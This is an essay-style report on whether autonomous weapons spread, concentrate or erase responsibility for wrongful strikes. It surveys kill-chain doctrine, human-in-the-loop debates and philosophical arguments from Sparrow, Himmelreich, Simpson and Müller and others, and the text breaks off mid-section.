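# Does Removing the Last Human from a Kill Chain Spread or Concentrate Responsibility?

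## The kill chain, its last human, and four senses of responsibility

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. The last human is the person who makes the final decision before the strike and could still stop it. In an ordinary air attack, this is usually the pilot or the operator of the weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once activated, so the last human is whoever activated it. Strictly speaking, then, automation moves the last human to an earlier step in the chain rather than removing them, and the person at that step knows less about the particular target.

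Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong people. Some think nobody can fairly be held responsible. Others expect blame to be spread thinly across everyone involved in the strike, and still others expect it to fall more heavily on commanders, developers and states. Part of the disagreement is real, and part comes from using the word "responsibility" for several different things.

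### Who does what in a strike

The usual list of steps in a kill chain is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

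According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, intelligence staff do most of the early work. To find a target, they point sensors where they expect one, based on the commander's guidance and their own study of the enemy, and nominate whatever looks promising. To fix it, they confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. They then track it, returning to the fix step, or even the find step, if the sensors lose it.

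Most of the judgement happens in the target step, which can also take the longest. Staff in the operations centre choose a weapon and a desired effect. They estimate the harm to civilians, check the target against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fight), and obtain approval for the attack. The legal adviser, whom American forces call a judge advocate, helps with the rules of engagement before operations and helps interpret them during operations. At the engage step, the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. Afterwards, intelligence staff assess what the strike did.

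Who can order an attack depends on the mission and the target. For missions planned in advance, the U.S. Air Force normally leaves that authority with the operator. For targets that turn up during the day, a joint force commander may delegate it to the air commander, who may pass it down to the head of the operations centre. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. So the last human may have the authority to decide on a strike, or may only decide whether to carry out one that somebody else has authorised. They could refuse to fire in either case.

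*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in the Iraq war that shows how fast a kill chain can move. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target, but Hussein survived. The bomber's crew had the last chance to stop the attack, but they had at most twelve minutes and presumably couldn't check for themselves who was in the building. If anybody made a blameworthy mistake that afternoon, it may well have been somebody further up the chain.

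Many people contributed to kill chains before anyone automated the final step. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded US air forces in the 2011 Libya campaign, said that one support organisation, the Air Force Targeting Center, had developed about 75 percent of the targets and 90 percent of the plans matching weapons to them. Formal responsibility is divided much less than the work. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) lists intelligence, operations, plans and fires staff, an air officer and a judge advocate in the core targeting team, but states that the "commander is responsible for the targeting effort."

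Two people outside the six steps also matter. The developer designs, trains and tests the weapon's software, possibly years before the war. An official then approves the weapon for use. In the United States, a Pentagon directive requires senior officials to give that approval for many autonomous weapons. Together, the developer and the official determine what the weapon will treat as a target, but neither can stop a particular strike.

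### In, on and off the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the last human's position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each strike, a person on the loop can only interrupt it, and a person off the loop (or "out of the loop") can do neither after launch.

The crew of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American remotely piloted aircraft, is in the loop because people on the ground choose the target and release the weapon. The standard example of a weapon with a person on the loop is C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) puts both C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome in this category. The most cited case of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that loiters over an area and classifies objects with machine learning. A United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2s may have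 hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to any operator, but nobody has shown publicly that a drone chose those targets by itself.

People apply these labels differently. C-RAM's operator certifies each target, which suggests a human in the loop, but has very little time to do it. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, said that this kind of involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Critics therefore consider the same operator out of the loop. In 2012, Human Rights Watch similarly classed a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its human supervisor had too little real oversight to matter. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard Law School clinic, pointed out in 2013 that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" was broad for a different reason, because it covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. In July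 2026, governments and experts still had not agreed on a meaning for "autonomous weapons", according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the term "loop" entirely, because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, has described a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The American judge James Baker argues that a human is always in it, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Both descriptions can fit the same weapon. Most of this confusion goes away if "the loop" means the decision to strike one particular target, which is how this report uses the term from here on. That definition doesn't resolve DiNapoli's other objection, that the term describes a person's position but not what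 the person contributes, since somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on still counts as in the loop.

Even a conscientious operator can come to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. This matters most for decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve, because checking is the person's whole contribution. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the American campaign, which relied on such a system, officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike order. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worried that approval could become "a mere formality". How often operators actually approve errors is an empirical question that this worry doesn't settle. If they do so often, the last human has already been partly removed from the kill chain in practice, despite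 still formally holding the role.

Other reasons to keep a person in place may have little to do with catching errors. DiNapoli lists nine roles that humans play in automated decisions, taken from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. One is to correct the system, and another is to be someone who can be held liable or censured under the law.

### Four questions under one word

Suppose a strike has killed a family in a car, and people ask who is responsible. They may be asking who is morally responsible, meaning who deserves blame. That depends on what each person did, how freely they acted, and what they could have foreseen. Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer deliberately programmed the weapon to attack civilians, the engineer is clearly to blame. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human intended the harm or acted carelessly. The philosophical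 dispute over a "responsibility gap" is mostly about hard cases.

A prosecutor asks whom a court can convict. Most serious crimes require a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a person can behave badly without it. The family's relatives might ask whom they can sue. The standard for a lawsuit is often lower, and the defendant may be a company or a state. Both are questions of liability. Oimann observes that much of the literature treats moral and legal responsibility together. This is understandable, since criminal law is largely about moral wrongs, but it makes many claims about responsibility gaps hard to assess.

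The relatives may care at least as much about who must explain what happened and put it right. This kind of responsibility, answerability, doesn't require fault. A defence ministry can owe a family an honest account, compensation and a change of procedure after an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

The last sense is purely descriptive and concerns whom people in fact blame, rightly or wrongly. Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person with little real control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

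Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide responsibility differently. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and "active responsibility", which is roughly the duty to prevent harm. Their scheme splits answerability into moral and public accountability, includes forward-looking responsibility, and doesn't treat the blame people actually assign as a separate kind of gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility but not in culpability. On that account, whether there is a responsibility gap depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

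"Spread", "concentrate" and "gap" need the same care. They depend on how many people bear responsibility, how much each bears, and whether anyone bears it.

| Sense | Spread | Concentrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved blame | Many people are at fault, each perhaps only slightly | One person, or a few, are seriously at fault | The harm was wrongful, yet nobody is a fair target of blame |
| Liability | Prosecutors or victims have a case against many people or bodies | They have a case against one defendant, for the whole crime or loss | No prosecution or claim can succeed |
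| Answerability | Several offices each owe part of the explanation and repair | One office owes all of it | Nobody has the duty |
| Actual blame | People blame many contributors, each mildly | People blame one contributor heavily | People find nobody to blame |

Removing one person from a kill chain need not increase the blame that the others deserve. Suppose an analyst knowingly labels a hospital as an ammunition depot, and a pilot sees that it is a hospital and bombs it anyway. Both are fully to blame. Responsibility has spread to two people, but the pilot's guilt does not reduce the analyst's. If the pilot is replaced by a machine that bombs whatever the analyst labels, the pilot's blame disappears. None of it passes to the analyst, who did the same thing with the same knowledge and is as guilty as before.

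The analyst's responsibility can still change, but something about the analyst has to change first. An analyst who is merely careless, and who knows that no pilot will look at the building before the bomb falls, is taking a bigger risk with other people's lives than one who can count on a second look. The army might also give the analyst new duties when it removes the pilot. These are reasons for more blame, and one has to show that they hold in the case at hand. (Some philosophers would add that a person bears less responsibility when the harm also needed somebody else's act. On that view too, the measure is the person's own contribution.)

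Compensation is based on the victim's loss, which is a more or less definite amount, so if one defendant drops out of a lawsuit, the others may have to pay more. Prison sentences have no such total, and a court can convict two people of the same murder without halving the guilt of either. Experiments can test whether the public treats blame as a fixed sum.

### An invented drone

We can use a simple case to compare these claims numerically. An army uses a drone to search an area for mobile rocket launchers. An intelligence analyst has defined the class of vehicle that counts as a target. A developer has trained the recogniser, the software that picks out such vehicles in the camera image. A commander orders each drone launch. When the recogniser flags a vehicle, an operator looks at the video and confirms or rejects the target. The drone strikes only if the operator confirms.

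In 1 launch in 100, the recogniser mistakenly proposes something outside the class, such as a civilian lorry. The operator catches 9 in 10 of these errors. The army is considering a second version of the drone, identical except that it has no operator and strikes whatever the recogniser proposes.

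## Philosophical arguments for and against a responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed for a harm only if they had some control over whether it happened and knew, or could have found out, that it might. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition, but one who skipped two services to save money meets both, even though neither could stop the car at the moment of the crash. Those who believe in a responsibility gap think that once a machine takes the last step of a kill chain, everyone involved may be like the first driver. Most of their critics reply that somebody in the chain was negligent, or at least knew that such machines sometimes fail and chose to use one.

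Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says a responsibility gap exists when a machine that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. If a drone mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher in thick smoke, a careful pilot might well have made the same mistake without deserving blame. In that case, the drone's mistake doesn't create a gap in blame, because a human wouldn't have been to blame either.

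### From learning machines to killer robots

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. As Oimann explains, we have a workable rule for ordinary machines. The developers are at fault if the machine doesn't perform as they specified, and the user is at fault if it does but is used unlawfully. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this rule, because its behaviour comes to depend on data that its developers didn't see and its users didn't choose. Matthias concluded that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

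How far this applies to a weapon depends on when the learning happens. If developers freeze a recogniser after training and testing it, it may still surprise them in unusual conditions, but they can measure how often it goes wrong. They can't do this for one that keeps learning in the field.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction and no confusion about its orders. The aircraft has reasons for what it does (perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much), but they don't justify the attack. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try. The argument has four premises:

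1. In a just war, there must be someone whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths.
2. We can't justly hold the programmer responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. We can't justly hold the commander responsible either.
4. We can't hold the machine responsible.

It follows that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow gives three arguments for the premise about just war. If nobody will answer for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. The laws of war must also apply to somebody, since a rule against attacking civilians achieves little if nobody counts as the attacker. Sparrow accepts that wars produce some accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, but objects to weapons for which this is the typical result.

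Sparrow would blame the programmers if they were negligent. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

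The obvious alternative is to hold the officer who ordered the weapon into battle responsible. We already do this when artillery shells land off target, because officers accept that risk when they give the order to fire. Sparrow thinks this is fair for existing weapons, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Orders would influence what such a weapon did but not determine it, so the officer would be blamed for a choice they didn't make.

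That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering we would regret having caused if the machine turned out to be innocent. Dismantling a drone doesn't qualify. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a human soldier would gain us nothing morally.

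Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children have enough autonomy that the adults who send them to fight don't control what they do, but they understand too little of its moral significance to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to stay in the same middle ground for the foreseeable future. An army could still punish the commander, but it would risk punishing someone for actions the commander couldn't control. So these weapons are unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officers who use them.

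This argument is easy to apply too widely. Sparrow's aircraft has something like beliefs and values of its own and can revise them, but the hypothetical drone that looks for rocket launchers only searches for a class of vehicle that an analyst defined. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) stress that the argument covers a narrow range of machines, those sophisticated enough to choose their own goals yet unable to feel pain. They thought no semi-autonomous or remotely controlled robot of their day fell within that range.

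Sparrow expected armies to move toward removing humans from strike decisions, and thought that requiring a human to approve each strike would only postpone the problem. Combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link between weapon and operator, and weapons that wait for approval will tend to lose to those that don't.

### Does every wrongful death need a culprit?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that a war can be just even if nobody is responsible for some of the deaths. Their argument starts with a bridge that collapses and kills people. If somebody drove a 7-ton truck over it when it was marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably also the inspector who approved the work. But nobody is to blame if everyone did their job and the bridge fell because of rainfall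 that comes once in 300 years, since making it strong enough to survive would have used up money that could have done more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller define a system's tolerance level as the degree of reliability it ought to have. People are to blame for failures that this standard required them to prevent but not for other failures, though they may still owe compensation for those. For example, a company that sells a malaria drug might owe something to a patient who hallucinates as a side effect, even if it was right to sell the drug and the side effect is as rare as it ought to be.

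For an autonomous weapon, the standard would be a limit on how often it may attack the wrong people. If the right standard allowed one non-combatant death for every 100 combatants killed, some civilians would die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this and call it a gap in blameworthiness, but they don't think it makes the weapon wrong to use. They think that depends on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

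Simpson and Müller illustrate fairness partly with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that we expect 40 deaths. Halving everybody's risk would leave 20 expected deaths. Nearly eliminating the risk for 19 million people while raising it fivefold for the other million would leave 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it sacrifices some people for the others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons don't do this, even though they protect one side's soldiers and expose the other side's civilians to malfunctions, because those civilians already face a risk from human soldiers. If the weapons make fewer mistakes than the soldiers would, everybody is safer, although the soldiers gain more than the civilians.

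So they set two requirements. The weapon must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. In 1,000 launches, the invented drone would make about one wrongful strike with its operator and about 10 without. If the army could have kept the operator, it hasn't made the risk as low as it could, so it can't excuse the roughly nine extra strikes as unavoidable failures of a good system. If enemy jamming rules out an operator, the army can perhaps excuse them, provided that an all-human force would have put civilians at greater risk.

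Sparrow could reply that the aircraft in the original example kills deliberately, like a child soldier, rather than because of a malfunction. But Simpson and Müller don't think that child soldiers create a gap either. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children, armed them and led them into massacres, and is responsible for the people they killed. Giving weapons to somebody who isn't competent to use them is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger in 1993 by two ten-year-olds, whom nobody had armed and sent out to fight. Assuming that the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it.

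This seems right for weapons that are less competent than soldiers. It works less well for a weapon that is usually more reliable than a soldier but occasionally does something terrible, because using it may not be negligent. For such a weapon, Simpson and Müller have to rely on their argument about risk, which depends on disputed facts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Cheap weapons might also make wars more frequent, which could increase the overall risk to civilians even if each operation were safer. Simpson and Müller take this worry seriously but set it aside as a separate objection.

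They have less to say about respect. They predict that people will get used to robots, as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts, and that being killed by one will stop seeming disrespectful. Perhaps it will, but people can get used to things they were right to object to. Getting used to robots also won't help relatives learn who killed their son or why.

### What the programmer and the commander control

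Other critics accept that somebody must be responsible, and argue that such a person exists. Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that programmers can be responsible because they control when and how the weapon learns and can predict its "non-local" behaviour, which presumably means the general pattern and not each individual strike. This is a good reply to the comparison with parents, because a programmer can freeze the software before the weapon goes to war, whereas parents can't stop their children from learning after they leave home. A programmer who leaves the learning on can hardly use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse.

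The difficulty is that predictions about the general pattern come from tests, and an enemy has every reason to create conditions that the tests didn't cover. Oimann makes a further point. A manufacturer's responsibility for making a weapon safe doesn't replace the responsibility of those who use it, so showing that the programmer answers for the design doesn't show that anybody answers for a particular attack. (Oimann adds that this line is getting blurry, because developers now make some of the decisions about targets that users used to make.)

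Himmelreich looks to the commander instead, and begins by defining control. A commander controls an outcome if there is some order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave it, and in none of them if the commander didn't. So a commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound controls whether the bombing happens. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack any legitimate targets it finds doesn't control the bombing of a particular target, because in a slightly different situation the weapon might have hit something else or nothing. But that commander does control whether anyone in the region faces a risk of bombing.

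Himmelreich argues that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. In one example, a killer has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but is obviously responsible. Since a military commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and one of the rangers die. The rescue commander may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for the decision. As for knowledge, any military commander knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test new weapons to find out how often.

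Himmelreich describes the outcome that the commander controls as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", given that the weapon is deployed. That is true whenever the commander launches, so controlling it amounts to little more than controlling the launch. This doesn't refute Himmelreich, but it means that the argument depends mainly on the plausible idea that people should answer for the risks they choose to impose, rather than on the definition of control. As Himmelreich acknowledges, the argument also applies only to commanders who have a real choice, which a lieutenant with orders to launch may not have.

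Other philosophers would hold the commander responsible for the actual bombing. Some think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend partly on luck. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver who could no longer brake in time.

Whether Himmelreich answers Sparrow depends on what Sparrow is asking for. If the relatives want to know who made the decision and why, the commander can tell them. But Sparrow also asks whom to try for a war crime, and a commander who took a reasonable risk doesn't deserve to go to prison. Criminal law also separately requires a mental element. Himmelreich claims only that the commander is answerable, and leaves open when the commander is also to blame. Oimann sees a risk of unfairness to commanders. They train their soldiers, but other people largely determine how the software behaves, so an army that holds commanders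 responsible for it may be doing so merely because of their position in the hierarchy.

### Whether the machine decides anything

Sparrow's case against blaming the commander relies on the weapon making its own choice, which several writers deny it does. Michael Robillard, in Oimann's summary, argues that an autonomous weapon is either a socially constructed institution or a genuine agent. If so, there is no middle ground for machines to share with child soldiers. A genuine agent might be responsible for its own actions, while an institution's "decisions" belong to the people who set up its rules. Johnson and Axinn similarly regard a weapon's decisions as human decisions that take effect after a delay. The lawyer Marco Sassòli thinks weapons and human beings differ in kind, so no amount of sophistication can turn a weapon into a human being.

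Himmelreich, on the other hand, accepts that a weapon decides things, in the thin sense that a driverless car decides to stop at a traffic light. Oimann thinks advanced weapons have some discretion because nobody has fixed each of their steps in advance, although their original programming and hardware still limit what they can do.

The dispute over whether weapons make decisions probably matters less than its participants think. If a weapon decides nothing, Sparrow can no longer argue that its decision comes between the commander and the deaths. But there could still be a responsibility gap, because people can fail to control or foresee what a mere tool does. When a bridge collapses, for example, there may be nobody to blame, even though the bridge decided nothing.

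Sven Nyholm offers a compromise in which the robot acts, but only as a junior partner in a team with humans. He compares it to a child who does some gardening at a parent's request while the parent watches. The comparison works well for a weapon with a person on the loop. It is less convincing for one that flies off without a data link, because no one can supervise it.

A few philosophers would hold the machine responsible. Daniel Tigard suggests that we could sanction it by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. These measures make sense for a defective weapon, but they look like repairs, and Sparrow's grieving relatives could reasonably object that nobody had been punished.

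### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens grant that programmers and machines can't be responsible, and that it would be unfair to impose responsibility on an officer. But they argue that Sparrow overlooked that an officer could volunteer for it. Somebody of high enough rank, perhaps the president, would write a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to take the blame and the punishment for whatever the weapons do. That person would need no other causal link to the deaths. This duty would come with high office, and the office-holder would also get the credit when things went well. Ship's captains already similarly take the blame for what their officers do.

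The proposal is attractive in practice because a president who faces prison if the weapons go wrong will want good evidence that they won't. If nobody is willing to sign, that suggests the weapons can't be trusted. Champagne and Tonkens don't favour using such weapons, and say that nobody should deploy them unless someone accepts the responsibility.

It is much less clear that the president would deserve the punishment. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that their proposal keeps the mechanism of scapegoating and removes only its arbitrariness. They expect the objection that this is a good policy compromise but not real moral responsibility, and reply that moral responsibility doesn't always require a causal connection to the act.

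But suppose two presidents sign the same document after the same careful checks. One president's weapons work perfectly and the other's destroy a village. If the signature makes punishment deserved, then one president deserves prison and the other praise, although they did the same thing. Those who believe in moral luck may accept this. Others will probably conclude that the signature created a duty to explain, resign or pay, but does not by itself establish guilt. Champagne and Tonkens appeal to the informed consent that patients give when they take part in medical research. Patients who consent to a risk give up some of their right to complain if it goes badly, but they don't become guilty of the result.

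Consent still matters. Sparrow objected that punishing the commander would be unfair to the commander, but someone who freely agreed to the arrangement and benefited from it has a weaker complaint. A president who signed without checking the weapons would also be reckless, but would deserve blame for sending out weapons that nobody had properly tested, even without a blank check. Accepting responsibility in advance can therefore concentrate punishment and the duty to explain in one person without concentrating the blame that people deserve.

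### Retribution and the blame of groups

Oimann groups the blank check with compensation schemes and other practical arrangements for dealing with harm when nobody is at fault, and objects that they don't give victims what they want. The objection draws on what John Danaher calls the retribution gap. Danaher cites evidence that people have an innate desire to punish somebody when a morally serious harm occurs. As robots take over more tasks, there will be more harms for which nobody is a suitable target of punishment.

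Danaher may well be right about the psychology, but a desire to punish somebody is not evidence that anybody deserves punishment. Satisfying that desire by blaming an operator or officer who had little control may do more damage than leaving it unsatisfied. Surveys and experiments would be needed to show how often people do this. In 2022, Danaher argued that responsibility gaps can be welcome, and that we should sometimes hand a decision to a machine without trying to close the resulting gap.

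Responsibility could also fall on the army, the state or the manufacturer as a whole. When many people contribute to a harm, the group sometimes seems responsible even though it would be unfair to blame any of its members. Oimann distinguishes this problem of many hands from a responsibility gap, because the group can still be held responsible.

Blaming a state for what its drone did only helps if groups can deserve blame, and philosophers disagree about that. Some regard groups as imperfect moral agents. Himmelreich mentions them alongside autonomous weapons as plausible examples of agents that can form beliefs and act but can't be responsible. If that is right, blaming the state replaces one agent that can't bear responsibility with another. Champagne and Tonkens have a similar doubt about punishment, since a fine only hurts a company by hurting the people who profit from it. But a defence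 ministry, unlike a drone, can at least explain a strike and compensate the victims' families, so the case for holding groups answerable is much stronger than the case for blaming them.

### Control before launch

Much recent work is about what kind of control would prevent a responsibility gap. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much control people must keep over the use of force. Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system respond to the moral reasons people have in the circumstances. Tracing requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

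Suppose the invented drone finds a rocket launcher parked beside a school at midday. The commander would have a strong reason to wait. The drone would be tracking that reason if it held its fire because of the children, which it couldn't do if it only recognised vehicles. Tracing requires that somebody on the human side understood what the drone could and couldn't recognise, and what this might mean for people on the ground. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust well enough to their surroundings.

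Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, argues that requiring a weapon to respond to moral reasons asks too much of it. A person who sets an office thermostat controls the temperature, even though the thermostat can't respond to moral reasons. If the cold makes a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill, the person who forgot to turn the heating up is at fault. No rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

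The example shows that a person can control a device that tracks nothing. It less clearly shows that control requires no tracking at all. The person in the office could respond to the colleague's condition until it was too late to change the setting. Once a drone has flown out of contact, neither a person nor the drone can respond to the children beside the launcher.

Wood answers that people can do their responding before the launch. Following Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes the policy loop, in which people set the rules for a weapon, from the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Humans need to be in the policy loop. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out only at night, when farmers are at home and tanks may still be moving. They can also limit its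 range, set it to switch off after an hour, or require several sensors to agree before it fires. If they want to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and the weapon does so, it has acted as an extension of their will. If it hits a bulldozer despite their precautions, they are in the same position as a soldier who throws a grenade into an enemy-held building, knowing that civilians could be inside.

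The International Committee of the Red Cross would not be satisfied with this. According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), it holds that humans must supervise such weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, and it wants a ban on those that target people. Wood replies to campaigners with similar views that requiring human control of each attack would force states to give up anti-missile defences that few people object to.

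Wood argues that decision-support systems often lead people to "offload" their will, because somebody who sees the machine's recommendation first, and trusts it more than their own judgement, isn't really deciding anything. On this view, a person who thinks hard about the limits of an autonomous weapon and then launches it may be more clearly responsible than a person who approves every strike. Sparrow raised a similar worry in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

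This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that keeping a human in the loop is enough to preserve responsibility. But Wood compares a conscientious user of an autonomous weapon with a passive user of a decision-support system. The analyst who approves targets might check them properly, and the officer who launches the autonomous weapon might accept its default settings. Wood does say that design and training can improve decision-support systems. So the comparison doesn't establish that removing the human makes responsibility clearer, though it does suggest that what people have to think about, and when, matters more than their place in the loop.

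Wood also assumes that the users act in good faith and understand the weapon's limitations, and that the weapon doesn't learn in the field. These are reasonable conditions to demand of an army, but they exclude Matthias's learning machines and many of the situations in which people expect a responsibility gap.

### When each argument goes through

Sparrow's argument seems strongest for a weapon that revises its own goals or keeps learning in combat, so nobody can predict what it will do. But the more unpredictable the weapon is, the harder it is to excuse the person who launches it. Releasing a weapon near civilians with no idea what it will attack is reckless, and we can blame people for recklessness even if they couldn't foresee the particular deaths. So extreme unpredictability excuses at most the programmer, and only if the programmer gave an honest warning.

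A gap in deserved blame arises only if everybody who built, approved and launched the weapon acted reasonably on what they could have known, and the weapon did something for which a human would have deserved blame. Suppose a well-tested drone, with a better record than human pilots, attacks a clearly marked ambulance in good light. No competent pilot would have made that mistake, and a pilot who did would deserve serious blame. But the commander took a sensible risk, the developers tested carefully, and the drone can't be guilty of anything. This case fits Himmelreich's definition as far as blame is concerned, and none of the critics has shown that it can't happen.

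Whether the lack of a culprit makes the drone wrong to use depends on what a just war requires. If somebody must deserve punishment whenever a weapon kills wrongfully, then a drone whose wrongful killings typically have no culprit is ruled out, however few there are. If somebody must only explain the death and put things right, the army can meet the requirement by deciding before the launch who that will be. Simpson and Müller don't think the lack of a culprit makes the drone wrong to use, provided that it is safer for civilians than human forces and as safe as anybody can make it. They leave open whether there are other reasons not to use it.

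The arguments from control work only if one person could have refused to launch, knew roughly how often the weapon goes wrong, and understood what it might meet on this particular mission. But three different people may each meet only one of these conditions. The developer knows the error rate but not the mission, the commander knows the mission but may have only a summary of the test results, and the authority to refuse may belong to someone above both of them.

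## Models of shared responsibility, with a worked example

When knowledge and authority are divided among several people in this way, it is hard to say who should answer for a wrongful strike. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

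Thompson rejected two usual answers, that responsibility lies with the people at the top of the hierarchy or with the organisation as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that blaming only the organisation means either blaming all its members equally or excusing them all, whatever each of them did. Thompson would instead look for individuals whose acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and who can't plead ignorance or compulsion.

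In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and added three more barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Nissenbaum, revisits all four. Many hands make it unclear who caused a harm. Developers call errors "bugs" and treat them as unavoidable, so nobody asks whether an error was somebody's fault. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them, often in the terms of service.

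All four could come up after the invented drone destroys a civilian lorry. The analyst, the developer and the commander blame one another. The developer adds that every recogniser makes mistakes, a spokesman says "the system" misidentified the vehicle, and the manufacturer's contract rules out claims. Removing the operator would mean one fewer person was involved, but it would make the computer easier to blame, because a machine would now take the last step. Cooper and colleagues similarly warn that when software displaces people, accountability may be lost too.

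The problem of many hands is different from a responsibility gap. With many hands, there are people who may be to blame, but we don't know which ones or how much. A good investigation can find that out, but it can't resolve a responsibility gap, because in a gap nobody is to blame. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, presents many hands as another way of thinking about the gap, which hides this difference.

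Thompson does think that something can be missing even after a thorough investigation. Once we have blamed everyone who contributed to a huge oil spill as much as they deserve, the harm still seems to exceed the sum of what they did. But this is a gap only if blame, like compensation, must match the size of the harm.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to quantify each person's share of responsibility, starting from causation. The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. This test fails when more people contribute than necessary. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single vote changed the result, but the voters still caused the win. So Chockler and Halpern also count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in a suitably altered situation,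 and they measure how much the situation has to change.

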